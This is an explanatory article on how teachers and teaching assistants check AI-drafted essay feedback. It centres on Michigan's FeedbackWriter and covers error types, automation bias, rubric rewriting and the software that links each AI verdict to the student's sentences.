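# Human review of AI-drafted feedback: linking each judgment to the text it rests on

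## What a person reviewing AI-drafted feedback has to check

AI-drafted feedback consists of comments or verdicts that an AI system writes about a piece of work for a person to accept, edit or reject. Schools and universities use it on essays, exam answers and mathematical proofs. The reviewer, usually a teacher or teaching assistant, checks the draft and is responsible for what the student receives. Some marking software helps by linking each AI judgment to the sentences in the student's text that it rests on. How much these links help depends on what the reviewer has to check, and a small case from an economics course illustrates most of that.

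In an introductory course at the University of Michigan, students wrote essays analysing either a price floor for almond milk or a tax on agricultural water, on the premise that consumers had come to prefer oat milk. Teaching assistants marked the essays against a rubric, a list of criteria judged one at a time. One criterion, or rubric item, required the student to identify almond milk and oat milk as "substitutes in consumption". One student wrote only that they were "substitutes". Economists distinguish substitutes in consumption, which buyers switch between, from substitutes in production, either of which a producer can make with the same resources.

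The teaching assistants used FeedbackWriter, a system that Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) built and tried out in the course, as described in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*. For each rubric item, its language model looks for the relevant sentences, gives a verdict of "met" or "missing", and drafts a comment. Here the drafted comment gave the student credit for identifying the role of substitutes and included a question about how they might further explore the relationship between almond milk and its alternatives. The teaching assistant kept the comment and added a question: "What kind of substitutes are they?" Without that question, the student could easily have concluded that the essay already satisfied the item. The reviewer also has to check the verdict, because Lu and colleagues report that the AI often marks "substitutes" alone as correct where instructors do not.

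### Four ways a draft can be wrong

A draft on the almond-milk item could fail because the model misread a passage, overlooked one, misapplied the criterion, or worded the comment badly.

A reviewer first has to check whether the model misread the student. If a student writes that the two milks are poor substitutes for people with a nut allergy, a model that treats the sentence as denying the general relationship has misread it. The model can also misread the assignment. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a mock statistics exam in Munich and found errors in about 7% of them, although the instructors had supplied the correct solutions. The most common error, with 34 cases, came from a single question about quartiles, where the model kept using the old table although the exam had just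 introduced a new one. In another 30 cases the model mistook a yes-or-no variable, whether a household had children, for the number of children.

Overlooking is harder to spot, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Suppose a student uses the word "substitutes" in the introduction and explains four paragraphs later that shoppers who switch to oat milk stop buying almond milk. A model that finds only the first sentence judges the answer without the explanation. People also overlook things. When Lu and colleagues spoke with five experienced teaching assistants who had already marked a set of essays, two realised that they had overlooked student mistakes, and two others that they had overlooked evidence satisfying an item. Models may be especially weak at noticing what a student has misunderstood. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) reported that they detected misconceptions at a rate of 5 to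 7%, substantially below that of human instructors.

Accepting plain "substitutes" is a misapplied criterion. The model found the right sentence and read it correctly, but held it to a looser standard than the instructor's. The standard can also be too strict. In a course on mathematical proof, *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that the model often located a real mistake but penalised it more heavily than the teaching assistants did. It also marked students down for omitting steps that the course's conventions allowed them to skip. On one late subproblem, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the model 33% of the time. In Munich, ten students correctly read a coefficient as 0.3021 euros, but the model rejected the answer because the template solution gave "30 cents". Models also sometimes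 apply criteria that nobody set. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 American school teachers through a pilot, and one complained that the AI "took points off for things not in the rubric".

This kind of error is hard to identify for two reasons. First, *Beyond Score Accuracy* found that the model's scores on separate criteria largely moved together, as if they measured one underlying quality, so a row of "met" verdicts may reflect a single general impression. Second, the instructor's standard is not always settled. The Michigan rubric required "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution"; one teaching assistant wanted an explanation of why the solution would work, while another accepted a solution that the student had merely named. On an item like that, a reviewer who overrides the AI may be correcting an error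 or may just be interpreting the rubric differently.

Last, the comment can be flawed even when the verdict is right. It may be too general to act on, as the almond-milk comment nearly was, give the answer away, or contradict itself. For example, 14 of the Munich comments printed one formula for the chi-squared statistic and explained a different one. Of the teachers who returned survey forms to Tian and colleagues, 24% called the AI's feedback vague or unhelpful and 18% called it incorrect or misleading. Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that are easy to spot from errors in convincing prose. Most students will notice that 30 cents and 0.30 euros are the same amount, but a first-term student, and perhaps a tired reviewer, may not notice when a smooth explanation confuses an ordinal variable with a nominal one.

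*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the feedback conflicts with its input (the submission or the assignment), with itself, or with the facts of the subject. That scheme suits an automatic screen for hallucinations. For a reviewer with an essay open, it seems more useful to sort errors by where to look: at the linked passage, the rest of the essay, the rubric, or the comment.

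The Munich exam used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its 7% figure does not show how often a current model errs. But stronger models do not automatically remove disagreements with human experts. Lu and colleagues had an expert judge 60 essays item by item and compared those judgments with three models' judgments. GPT-4o, which FeedbackWriter used, matched the expert on 84.6% of items. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both now superseded, matched on 85.8% and 85.7%.

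### Why one long block is slow to check

The Michigan essays had about 35 rubric items each. The expert needed more than 13 hours just to give verdicts on the 60 essays, or around 13 minutes an essay.

If the AI delivered its judgment of such an essay as one continuous block of text, the reviewer would have to separate the claims, match each to a criterion, and search the essay for the sentence behind it. She would also have to notice which of the 35 items were missing from the block. The teaching assistants whom Lu and colleagues interviewed already worked item by item. They read the essay through, then for each criterion skimmed it again for relevant sentences, judged them and wrote a comment. The repeated searching was much of what made the work slow and tiring. With a single block, the reviewer would still have to do all of that searching and would have a second text to read. Nobody in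 the Michigan study marked from such a block, so this is an inference from how markers work, not a measured difference.

Splitting the draft feedback by rubric item and linking each judgment to the sentences it rests on spares the reviewer most of the searching. It may also lead the reviewer to miss passages that the model overlooked, because a reviewer who searches the whole essay is more likely to find them.

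### Reliance, trust and automation bias

This kind of marking keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a machine proposes and a person decides before anything takes effect. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model proposes scores and feedback and the instructor stays responsible for the grade. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports that teaching assistants in the Michigan course had the final say on what to use, edit or discard. This arrangement makes a person responsible for each comment that goes out, but that person may not have checked it.

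A reviewer can go wrong in two directions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. On the essay with plain "substitutes", where the instructor's verdict would be "missing", the possibilities are these:

| AI verdict | Reviewer accepts it | Reviewer overrides it |
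|---|---|---|
| "Missing" (right) | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| "Met" (wrong) | Over-reliance | Error caught |

Over-reliance and under-reliance look the same to this student, who in either case never learns that the answer was incomplete.

The Michigan teaching assistants told Lu and colleagues that they could readily correct a wrong "missing" but were more likely to let a wrong "met" go by, and several preferred the AI to err on the strict side for that reason. A reviewer can refute a wrong "missing" with one sentence from the essay, but to catch a wrong "met" she has to notice by herself that two words are absent.

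Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It describes two forms, which older research found in settings such as aviation: people act on a system's wrong advice, and they miss problems that the system fails to flag. In marking, a teaching assistant makes the first mistake by accepting a wrong "met" after reading the word "substitutes". A teaching assistant makes the second by overlooking an essay's confusion of demand with quantity demanded because no comment pointed to it.

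The bias gets stronger when corrections take more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested emissions figures taken from company reports, and participants corrected fewer of them when a correction meant extra work. In marking, too, correcting a judgment takes more work than accepting it. A reviewer can accept "met" at a glance, but changing it to "missing" usually means sending the student a hint that helps without giving the answer away, which the Michigan teaching assistants found hard to write.

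Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude towards the system and reliance as observable behaviour. A teaching assistant with forty essays due by morning may distrust the AI and still accept its verdicts. The Michigan teaching assistants let 88.7% of the AI's verdicts stand, but that figure includes both right verdicts they accepted and wrong ones they missed, so by itself it cannot show whether they relied on the AI appropriately. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less. A marker who already thinks an item is missing, and sees that the AI has marked it "missing", has little reason to read the comment closely enough to find the wrong formula in it.

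Calibrated trust matches how often the system is right on the kind of case at hand. The kind of case is the most important part of that definition, as the Munich exam shows. About one in fourteen pieces of feedback across the exam contained an error, but the model made no errors on 13 of the 38 questions and was wrong almost half the time on the quartile question. A reviewer who relied on the average would have trusted the model too little on those 13 questions and far too much on the quartile question.

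### Two reasons to show the text behind a verdict

An interface that highlights the student's sentence beside the AI's verdict could show how the AI reached that verdict, or it could let a person check whether the verdict is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that only being able to check the verdict helps someone who has to decide an individual case, and that most research on explaining AI has tried to show how the AI reached its answer.

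A highlight can correctly show what the model based its verdict on even when the verdict is wrong. In the almond-milk item, suppose the word "substitutes" led the model to answer "met", and the highlight falls on the sentence containing that word. The reviewer can catch the error because the criterion's wording appears next to the sentence, which makes it clear that "in consumption" is missing. A highlighted sentence can also show clearly that the student met the item, even though the model reached its verdict from another part of the essay. The reviewer can still use that highlight to confirm the verdict, although it misreports the model's basis.

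Lu and colleagues describe their highlights as showing the sentences that informed each AI judgment. The teaching assistants mostly used them to find the evidence quickly and judge it for themselves, and they rarely corrected a highlight that was slightly off. When they disagreed with a judgment, however, some went back to the highlighted text to work out why the AI had made it.

Both purposes assume that the reviewer reads the highlighted text. Showing the text behind a judgment may make reviewers more confident without making them better at checking the machine. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put questions to a chatbot and attached no citations, one or five to its answers. Participants trusted answers with citations more, and they report that this held even when the citations were random. Participants checked the citations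 on only 9.77% of the answers that had any, and moving the mouse over a citation number counted as checking. When participants did check random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

Those participants were asking a chatbot whatever came to mind, and nobody's grade depended on the answer. A highlighted sentence in an essay is also easier to inspect than a web page. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment closer to teaching, in which tutors and online participants judged tutoring decisions. Written reasoning from the AI increased over-reliance, while highlighting the text had no significant effect on it.

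## Splitting feedback into evidence, verdict and comment

An evidence link connects a judgment to the particular sentences it rests on, so the judgment has to be narrow. A link from a paragraph that assesses a whole essay would highlight nearly everything. Splitting the feedback by rubric item helps, but the comment a student receives often states no judgment. For example, one of FeedbackWriter's drafts for the almond-milk item asks the student how almond milk relates to other milks in consumers' choices. Because a question is neither right nor wrong, the reviewer has to check the verdict behind it, "missing", and she can do that easily only if the software shows the verdict separately.

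FeedbackWriter therefore outputs the relevant sentences, the verdict and the comment separately for each rubric item. Its designers based this division on how teaching assistants already marked.

### How the teaching assistants worked

*Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (Lu, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 one-hour sessions with five teaching assistants in the Michigan course, held in autumn 2024 across four writing assignments. The assistants first marked their essays as usual. In the sessions, they reread some of those essays in Microsoft Word with AI comments in the margin, and thought aloud while comparing the comments with their own. Each AI comment showed the rubric item, the verdict, a drafted message and the instructors' stock message for that item.

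The assistants had different problems with searching, judging and writing. When searching, they overlooked things. After reading the AI's comments on several essays, one assistant said, "I feel like I'm not catching a lot of things." Their judgments were inconsistent, even within one person's marking. One assistant accepted "alternatives" in place of "substitutes" in one session and took off points for it in another. When writing, they found good hints hard to phrase and often used stock messages. They also had to switch between three or four browser tabs to consult the essay, the rubric and earlier comments.

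This is a good reason to separate the stages in software, because a reviewer who needs help finding a passage may not need help judging it. The study involved five experienced people from one course, so it cannot show how common each failure is. They had also judged every essay before seeing the AI's version, so the results do not show how well they would have caught the AI's errors in ordinary marking.

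### Three steps for each rubric item

FeedbackWriter first asks its model, GPT-4o, to list every sentence in which the student attempts to address the item. Failed attempts belong on the list, so even a "missing" verdict can have sentences attached to it. In the almond-milk essay, the sentence that says only "substitutes" should be listed whatever the verdict.

The model then writes a rationale, followed by the verdict. A language model produces text in order, so a rationale written after the verdict could not influence it. The prompt allows "met" only if every required element and term is present and accurate, but the model often accepts plain "substitutes".

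The model drafts the comment last. For a "met" item it drafts praise, and for a "missing" item it drafts a guiding question that points to the gap without revealing the answer. The prompt includes three example questions from the instructors.

The reviewer can correct the output of each step. She can move a highlight to other sentences or change where it starts and ends. She can flip the verdict with a checkbox, which also switches the drafted comment between praise and a guiding question. If the model has wrongly marked the almond-milk item "met", one click gives her a draft that at least treats the item as unfinished. The feedback box starts empty, and she can insert the drafted comment and edit it, ask for another draft, or write her own. A new draft uses the selected sentences and the verdict, so it reflects her corrections to either. The teaching assistants had a practical reason to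 correct verdicts, because they used them to assign scores.

The model's own errors carry forward in the same way. If it misses the paragraph where the student explains the relationship, it will probably give the verdict "missing" and then write a question that the student has already answered. A reviewer who saw only the question would have to work out what went wrong. If she also sees the selected sentences and the verdict, she can tell that the model missed the paragraph.

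Separating evidence from verdict might also make the verdict more accurate, but the results are uneven. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used one model call to extract the parts of an answer relevant to the rubric, and a second to assign the score from the extract and the full answer. Wang and colleagues compared this with a single call on 6,656 school answers and essays. On the essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers rose from 0.251 to 0.344, on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large disagreements count more than small ones. However, the share of scores that matched exactly fell from 28.0% to 26.9%. On biology questions, where marking mostly meant counting key points, two Llama models' agreement with human markers fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that on such simple rubrics, extraction mistakes can outweigh the benefit. The extra step also made marking slower.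 They tested no models that reason at length before answering, so the gain could well be different with current models.

### Rewriting items so that a verdict can be checked

The rubric was written for people who had taken the course and relied on knowledge the model lacked. Lu, Mahesh and colleagues found that the model often misjudged whether students had used "demand" and "quantity demanded" correctly when the rubric item did not define the terms. It could also reject a correct idea that was worded differently. On another item, it accepted an answer that only stated that a policy set a binding minimum wage, but one assistant wanted the student to explain the difference between binding and non-binding.

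While building FeedbackWriter, Lu and colleagues therefore rewrote items together with the instructors. Three of the changes, with the new versions paraphrased, were these:

| Original item | Rewritten item | What the rewrite supplies |
|---|---|---|
| "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" | Explain why there is a deadweight loss, and say that it is large because the government bought up the surplus | The depth required |
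| "Explain that farmers need water to produce" | Show that farmers demand water, or analyse how they are affected as buyers of it | An accepted alternative |
| "Point out why the public good in the article has free-riders" | The same, with free-riders explained as people who benefit without paying | The meaning of a term |

Deadweight loss is the value that society loses when a market produces too much or too little. Two markers can disagree about whether an analysis is "thorough", but a reviewer can usually tell from a few sentences whether the student explained why the loss exists. The rewritten item is also narrower than the old one. The teaching assistants knew that a thorough welfare analysis should also cover the gains to consumers and producers, but the rewritten item mentions neither. Unless other items cover those gains, a student can now meet the requirement with a less complete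 analysis.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends that each criterion in an AI-marked rubric contain everything needed to apply it. For instance, a criterion should name Ottawa rather than just require the answer to mention Canada's capital. This would also help a human reviewer, who would otherwise have to remember or look up the answer to each of 35 items. The paper also recommends that each criterion test exactly one thing, and that most criteria containing "and" be split.

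However, splitting a criterion can change the marks. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) considers what should happen when the points for a compound criterion are divided equally among its parts. Suppose an item is worth four points and requires two things. A student who does only one of them scores zero, but would score two if the item were split in two. If the item instead accepts either thing, that student scores four and would drop to two after the split. The rewritten item about farmers is the second kind, so it has to stay a single item.

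Some evidence suggests that clearer items improve the verdicts. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added context and sample essays to scoring rubrics and had the model judge each criterion separately. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters about word choice rose from 0.439 to 0.554, on a measure of how similarly two raters rank the same essays. But for a Llama model judging the same criterion separately, the additions lowered agreement from 0.547 to 0.507. In Michigan, the teaching assistants overrode far fewer verdicts on the second assignment than on the first. Lu and colleagues credit this to better-specified items, though the two assignments also covered different material.

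Lu and colleagues suggest using disagreements between the AI and the instructors to find items that need rewriting. Using disagreements among several AI models instead would save the instructors' time. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried this with five models from three companies. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most, without seeing any human ratings. On news summaries, the five models then agreed with one another more, but their agreement with expert raters did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. They did not test essay marking, but the same problem seems likely to arise there. If an item is vague, models can agree on a reading that the instructor never intended, and only the instructor can point out the mistake.

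### Choosing the size of the pieces

FeedbackWriter gives one verdict per rubric item. A system could instead give one verdict for the whole essay, or let the reviewer accept or reject individual sentences of feedback.

Whole-essay judgments are hard to link to evidence, but they are not clearly less accurate. Huynh and colleagues compared overall scores and scores on separate criteria, each against human ratings of the same kind. When GPT-4o scored all the criteria in one go, the separate scores mostly agreed better with the human raters on one of three essay tasks, and the overall score mostly did better on the other two. The main reason to use the rubric item as the unit is therefore that it helps the reviewer. It matches how the teaching assistants already worked and gives the reviewer a definite claim to check against a few sentences.

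Once a system uses rubric items, it seems better to have the model judge each one in a separate request. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, do this by default to avoid the halo effect, in which a general impression of a piece of work affects the score on every criterion. However, their main findings were the same when the models read the whole rubric at once. Huynh and colleagues found that models agreed better with human raters when given separate requests in most of their comparisons. The gap was widest on a task where models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a text had followed its instructions. There, GPT-4o's agreement with the raters was 0.464 with separate requests and 0.167 with a single one, and the single request pushed the answers heavily towards "yes". In essay marking, that would mean more wrong "met" verdicts, the kind that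 the Michigan assistants found hardest to catch. FeedbackWriter works on each item separately, which takes roughly a hundred model calls per essay, with about 35 items and three steps for each.

Feedback can be split further, into single sentences, because one comment can contain several claims. The almond-milk comment contained credit to the student for identifying the role of substitutes, followed by a question, and a reviewer might want to delete the credit and keep the question.

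AICoFe, a system at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, lets teachers work in this way. Becerra, Palma and Cobos (2026) built it for oral presentations, which classmates and teachers score against a rubric and comment on. Three language models from different companies each turn those scores and comments into a draft with a paragraph on strengths, one on weaknesses and one on next steps. The teacher picks sentences or whole paragraphs from the three drafts, combines them and edits the result. The system stores which model wrote each sentence and shows the teacher how much of the final feedback came from each model and how much she changed.

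That record is useful for studying how teachers edit, but it differs from FeedbackWriter's links. It connects a sentence of feedback to the model that wrote it, not to a moment in the presentation. To check a draft's claim that the student rushed the conclusion, the teacher has to search the evaluators' comments or the video herself. The models never receive the presentation, so their drafts can be no better grounded than the comments they summarise.

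Becerra and colleagues argue that using three models reduces the risk of one model's systematic errors reaching students, which may be true when the drafts differ and the teacher notices. But agreement between the drafts is weak evidence that they are right, since all three models work from the same comments and models tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared AI judges from several companies on rubric criteria and found that they gave the same wrong verdict more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

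AICoFe's evaluation does not show whether choosing feedback sentence by sentence helps a teacher catch errors. *AICoFe Demo* (Becerra, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports a deployment with 65 students, nearly all of whom rated the finished feedback, giving it high marks for coherence and usefulness. The students saw only what the teachers had chosen to send, so we can't tell from their ratings whether teachers rejected the sentences they should have. Choosing among three well-written drafts could even lead a teacher to focus on the wording rather than on whether the claims are true.

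### What item-by-item comments miss

The main drawback of splitting feedback into separate items is that a student can misunderstand something that no single item captures. Lu, Mahesh and colleagues describe an assignment in which one item required students to mention that automation and labour are substitutes. One student's essay showed no grasp of any relationship between the two. The AI told the student to mention that they were substitutes, and added that this would help explain why firms automate when labour costs rise. A student could follow that advice by adding a sentence, and the item would then count as met. The teaching assistant thought the AI's comment would not help the student understand what was happening, and wanted to guide the student through how the demand for automation was shifting.

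The same problem came up when the course used FeedbackWriter. Lu and colleagues found that when a student had left out the welfare analysis or confused demand with quantity demanded, assistants replaced several item-level comments with one about the underlying concept. A student who receives five separate hints may fix five sentences without noticing that the errors share a cause.

A reviewer can merge comments and still keep the verdicts separate. For example, four items can stay marked "missing", each with its own sentences, while one comment covers all four. Separate verdicts are useful for checking the AI's work, but a combined comment may serve the student better. FeedbackWriter drafts one comment per item, so for now the reviewer has to combine them by hand. Lu and colleagues mention grouping rubric items as a possible improvement, mainly to save time.

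Other problems fall outside the list of items. One item in the earlier study asked students to explain why the third party harmed by a market had no say in it. Some students had chosen animals or the environment as the third party, which made the explanation unnecessary. Another student used concepts outside the scope of the assignment, and no item covered that. FeedbackWriter lets the reviewer attach a comment to any passage, but she has to notice the problem without a prompt. A full column of verdicts could easily make the essay look completely checked.

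How much this matters depends on the assignment. The Michigan essays had to follow a set line of analysis, and the instructors could list most of what they wanted to see. Lu and colleagues expect the approach to suit similar work, such as interpreting results in a statistics course or justifying a design against stated requirements in engineering. They expect it to work less well for essays whose quality lies in style or narrative flow, which a marker cannot easily break down into items.

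## Attaching judgments to sentences and moving between them

Once FeedbackWriter's model has listed the sentences relevant to a rubric item, the software has to find those sentences in the essay, highlight them and connect each highlight to the right verdict. The model's list is only text, so it can misquote the student or include a sentence the student never wrote. If the software doesn't check the list against the essay, it may highlight the wrong passage in a way that looks the same as a correct highlight.

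A typical procedure runs as follows:

1. The software saves a fixed copy of the essay and sends it to the model with the rubric item.
2. The model returns its verdict and a pointer to each relevant passage, in a format such as JSON that a program can read field by field.
3. The software looks up each pointer in the saved copy and works out where the passage starts and ends.
4. It flags or discards any pointer that leads nowhere.
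5. It stores an anchor, the data it will need to find the passage again.
6. It draws the highlight and ties it to the feedback box for that rubric item.

Most of the difficulty lies in the pointer.

### Three ways for a model to point at text

The software can number the sentences and ask the model for numbers. It can ask for a word-for-word quotation and search the essay for it. Or it can ask for character positions, counted from the start of the essay. Here is how each might work for a sentence in the almond-milk essay:

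| Pointer | Example | How it fails | How software can detect the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence number | 7 | The number belongs to another sentence, or to none | A number beyond the last sentence is obvious. A wrong number within range shows up only against a second clue, such as the sentence's opening words |
| Quotation | "Almond milk and oat milk are substitutes" | The model alters the wording, or the phrase occurs more than once | The search finds no match, or several |
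| Character positions | 1204 to 1244 | The positions are off by a few characters or more | The passage starts or ends in the middle of a word, or differs from a stored quotation |

Sentence numbers are short, and a model that cites a sentence by number can't misquote it. But in an essay of 40 sentences, every number from 1 to 40 matches a real sentence, so checking that the sentence exists won't reveal a wrong number within that range. The numbers also depend on how the software divides the text. If it treats the full stop in "U.S." as the end of a sentence, the highlight may cover only a fragment.

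Quotations are easier to check, because a made-up sentence will usually match nothing in the essay. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Word add-in that makes this check. A writer might ask for all the places where the verb tenses disagree. GPT-4o returns a comment for each place, along with the exact words it applies to. The add-in searches the document for those words and discards the comment if it can't find them.

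Models do not always copy text exactly, even when told to. In *FOXGLOVE*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 69 school essays from writing instructors and four models, and required every model comment to quote complete sentences verbatim. On the first attempt, between 1.3% and 9.4% of each model's responses failed one of the format checks, and the most common fault overall was a quotation that did not match the essay. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Next 80B kept paraphrasing the same few passages through eight rounds of retries, until Liu and colleagues corrected the quotations by hand. They had set the models' temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to zero, so a retry was likely to reproduce the error. Newer models may copy more reliably, but checking quotations against the essay takes almost no effort.

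An accurate quotation can also be ambiguous if it matches more than one place in the text. An essay on milk markets might contain the word "substitutes" six times. When a passage is not unique, AnchoredAI widens it from the word to the sentence, then to the paragraph and, if necessary, the section, until it matches only one place. The add-in sends this wider passage, which Lou and colleagues call an anchoring context window, back to the model so that the comment suits that place. Under the annotation standard from W3C, the body that sets standards for the web, software should instead treat every match as selected. That makes sense for a reader correcting a repeated typo, but for a rubric item it could highlight five irrelevant sentences along with the right one.

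A model that quotes a long passage has more words to get wrong. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Benjamin Young discusses a scheme that identifies a passage by its opening and closing words, with optional context on either side. The model would then copy only a few words, and the software would take the rest of the passage from the essay. If the closing words also occur further down, the highlight could run on for paragraphs.

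Character positions are precise, but they can select the wrong text after an edit. In W3C's example, positions 4 to 7 of the alphabet select "efg", because counting starts from zero and the end position is excluded. If someone inserts one letter at the start, the same positions select "def". Programs can also count characters differently. Python counts an italic *P* pasted from an equation editor as one character, while JavaScript may count it as two. In a system that uses Python on the server and JavaScript in the browser, such as FeedbackWriter, that symbol could shift every later highlight by one character. W3C therefore requires software to count whole characters rather than the units a programming language stores them in.

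It is also awkward to ask a language model for character positions, because it processes text in chunks of several letters and has to work out character counts indirectly. It seems better to have the model return either a sentence number with the sentence's opening words or a full quotation, and let the software calculate the positions.

These checks show only that the passage is in the essay, not that it is relevant or that it influenced the verdict.

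### Matching an altered quotation

Suppose a student wrote, "Because almond milk and oat milk are substitutes, many shoppers will switch to oat milk." The model quotes this as "Since almond milk and oat milk are substitutes, many shoppers switch to oat milk."

An exact search compares the two character by character and finds no match. The software can then normalise both texts, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as double spaces or curly quotation marks, and search again. AnchoredAI does this for spacing and punctuation. This would match a quotation with a missing comma, but here the words differ.

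The next step is fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. One simple score counts the words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other, divides by the number of words in the longer sentence, and subtracts the result from 1. In this case it takes two edits, replacing "Since" with "Because" and inserting "will". The student's sentence is the longer, at 15 words, so the score is

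1 − 2/15 = 0.87.

The software calculates this score for every sentence in the essay and keeps the highest. If the second-highest score is 0.29, for "Many shoppers will switch to soy milk", there is little doubt about which sentence the judgment refers to. With a threshold of 0.85, the software accepts the match and highlights the student's sentence.

Lowering the threshold would let in more wrong sentences, and raising it would lose more right ones. But no threshold can separate harmless changes from serious ones. Suppose the model had instead returned, "Because almond milk and oat milk are substitutes in consumption, many shoppers will switch to oat milk." This also takes two edits, and the longer sentence now has 17 words, so the score is

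1 − 2/17 = 0.88.

That is slightly higher than the score for the harmless paraphrase, even though the model added the two words whose absence should make the verdict "missing". A quotation that inserted "not" before "substitutes" would score even higher, at 0.94.

A reviewer who saw only the model's altered quotation would reasonably conclude that the student had met the item. The interface should therefore always show the student's own sentence and mark inexact matches so that the reviewer knows to compare the two. An altered quotation may also mean that the model misread the sentence when it gave its verdict.

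*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that extracts data from scientific papers into a table for researchers to correct. SCILIRE uses fuzzy matching to compare each value in the table with the text of the paper, and shows the strength of the match as a graded signal. Researchers can check the weak matches first, but a value with a strong match can still be wrong, for example when the model copies a temperature exactly from the wrong experiment.

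For marking, a warning like SCILIRE's seems safer than discarding comments that can't be placed, as AnchoredAI does. A reviewer with 35 rubric items needs to see a verdict for every item, including any whose link has failed, whereas a writer loses little by missing one suggestion out of fifteen.

### Keeping links in place when the text changes

An essay usually stays the same while a teaching assistant marks it, but the student may revise it afterward, and a shared document can change at any time. Anchors that consist only of character positions, which W3C calls "very brittle", point to the wrong text as soon as someone adds or deletes words in an earlier paragraph.

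W3C's text-quote selector instead stores the exact passage, along with snippets of the text just before and after it. For the word "substitutes" in the example above, the snippets could be "almond milk and oat milk are" and "many shoppers will switch". If the student adds a new introduction, the software can still find the word, and the snippets distinguish it from other uses of "substitutes".

The standard lets software store several descriptions of the same passage, in case one stops working. It also allows a search within a search, such as a phrase inside a particular paragraph. A program that has stored both positions and words could look for a passage in this order:

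1. Go to the old positions and check whether the stored words are still there.
2. If not, search the whole text for the words, and use the snippets to choose between several matches.
3. If there is no exact match, try fuzzy matching.
4. If that fails too, keep the comment but show that its passage is gone.

Another approach is to update the links after every edit. CHORUS, a tool for professional translators, shows suggestions from seven AI agents that each look at one aspect of quality, such as terminology or style. After each edit, it compares every suggestion with the latest draft word by word and redraws the suggestions to fit (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

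A judgment can become wrong after an edit even when its anchor still finds the right sentence. If the student changes "substitutes" to "substitutes in consumption", a good anchor will lead to the revised sentence, but the attached verdict "missing" will now be wrong. AnchoredAI addresses this with what Lou and colleagues call update-aware retrieval. When a writer returns to a comment after editing, the software works out what has changed near the anchor and widens the context window until it covers both the original passage and the change. The model receives that window, the whole current document and the earlier conversation about the comment. It can then repeat, withdraw or adjust its advice, or acknowledge that the writer has fixed the problem. Lou and colleagues' experiment did not test how well this works, because they switched off conversations within comments.

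FeedbackWriter uses the rubric to connect the two drafts. When a teaching assistant marks a revised essay, each rubric item's feedback box also shows the assistant's comment on that item from the first draft, and a separate panel shows what the student added and deleted. This connection works even if the student has rewritten every sentence, because the rubric item is the same. The assistant still has to judge whether the revision addresses the earlier comment.

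### Moving between a comment and its sentences

FeedbackWriter shows the essay on the left and the feedback boxes on the right. The two panels often differ in length, so a comment and the sentence it is about can be far apart. Lu and colleagues therefore added two-way navigation. Selecting a feedback box scrolls the essay to the linked sentences, and selecting a highlighted passage scrolls the feedback panel to the boxes that refer to it.

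To do this, the software needs a list of links, each of which pairs one rubric item with the start and end of one passage. Lu and colleagues specify the basic behaviour in each direction. The following is one reasonable way to extend it to the harder cases:

| The reviewer selects | The software finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A feedback box | One linked passage | The essay scrolls to the passage and emphasises it |
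| A feedback box | Several linked passages | The essay scrolls to the earliest one, emphasises all of them, and shows a counter such as "1 of 3" with buttons to move between them |
| A feedback box | No linked passage | The essay stays where it is, and the box gives the reason |
| A highlighted passage | One rubric item | The feedback panel scrolls to that item's box |
| A highlighted passage | Several rubric items | The feedback panel scrolls to the nearest box and outlines the others, or a small menu lists them all |

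The counter matters when a student mentions substitutes in the introduction and explains the relationship only later. If the software scrolls to the introduction without indicating that there is a later passage, the reviewer may reject a correct judgment of "met".

With about 35 items per essay, the linked passages are likely to overlap. A sentence about shoppers switching to oat milk could bear on both the item about substitutes and one about falling demand for almond milk. When the reviewer clicks somewhere in the essay, the software finds every relevant item by checking which linked passages contain that spot.

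An item can have no linked passage because the model found no attempt to address it, or because the software couldn't locate the quotation the model returned. If the box displays only "missing", the reviewer can't tell which happened. The reviewer should search the essay before accepting the verdict in either case, but has more reason to expect a relevant sentence after a failed match.

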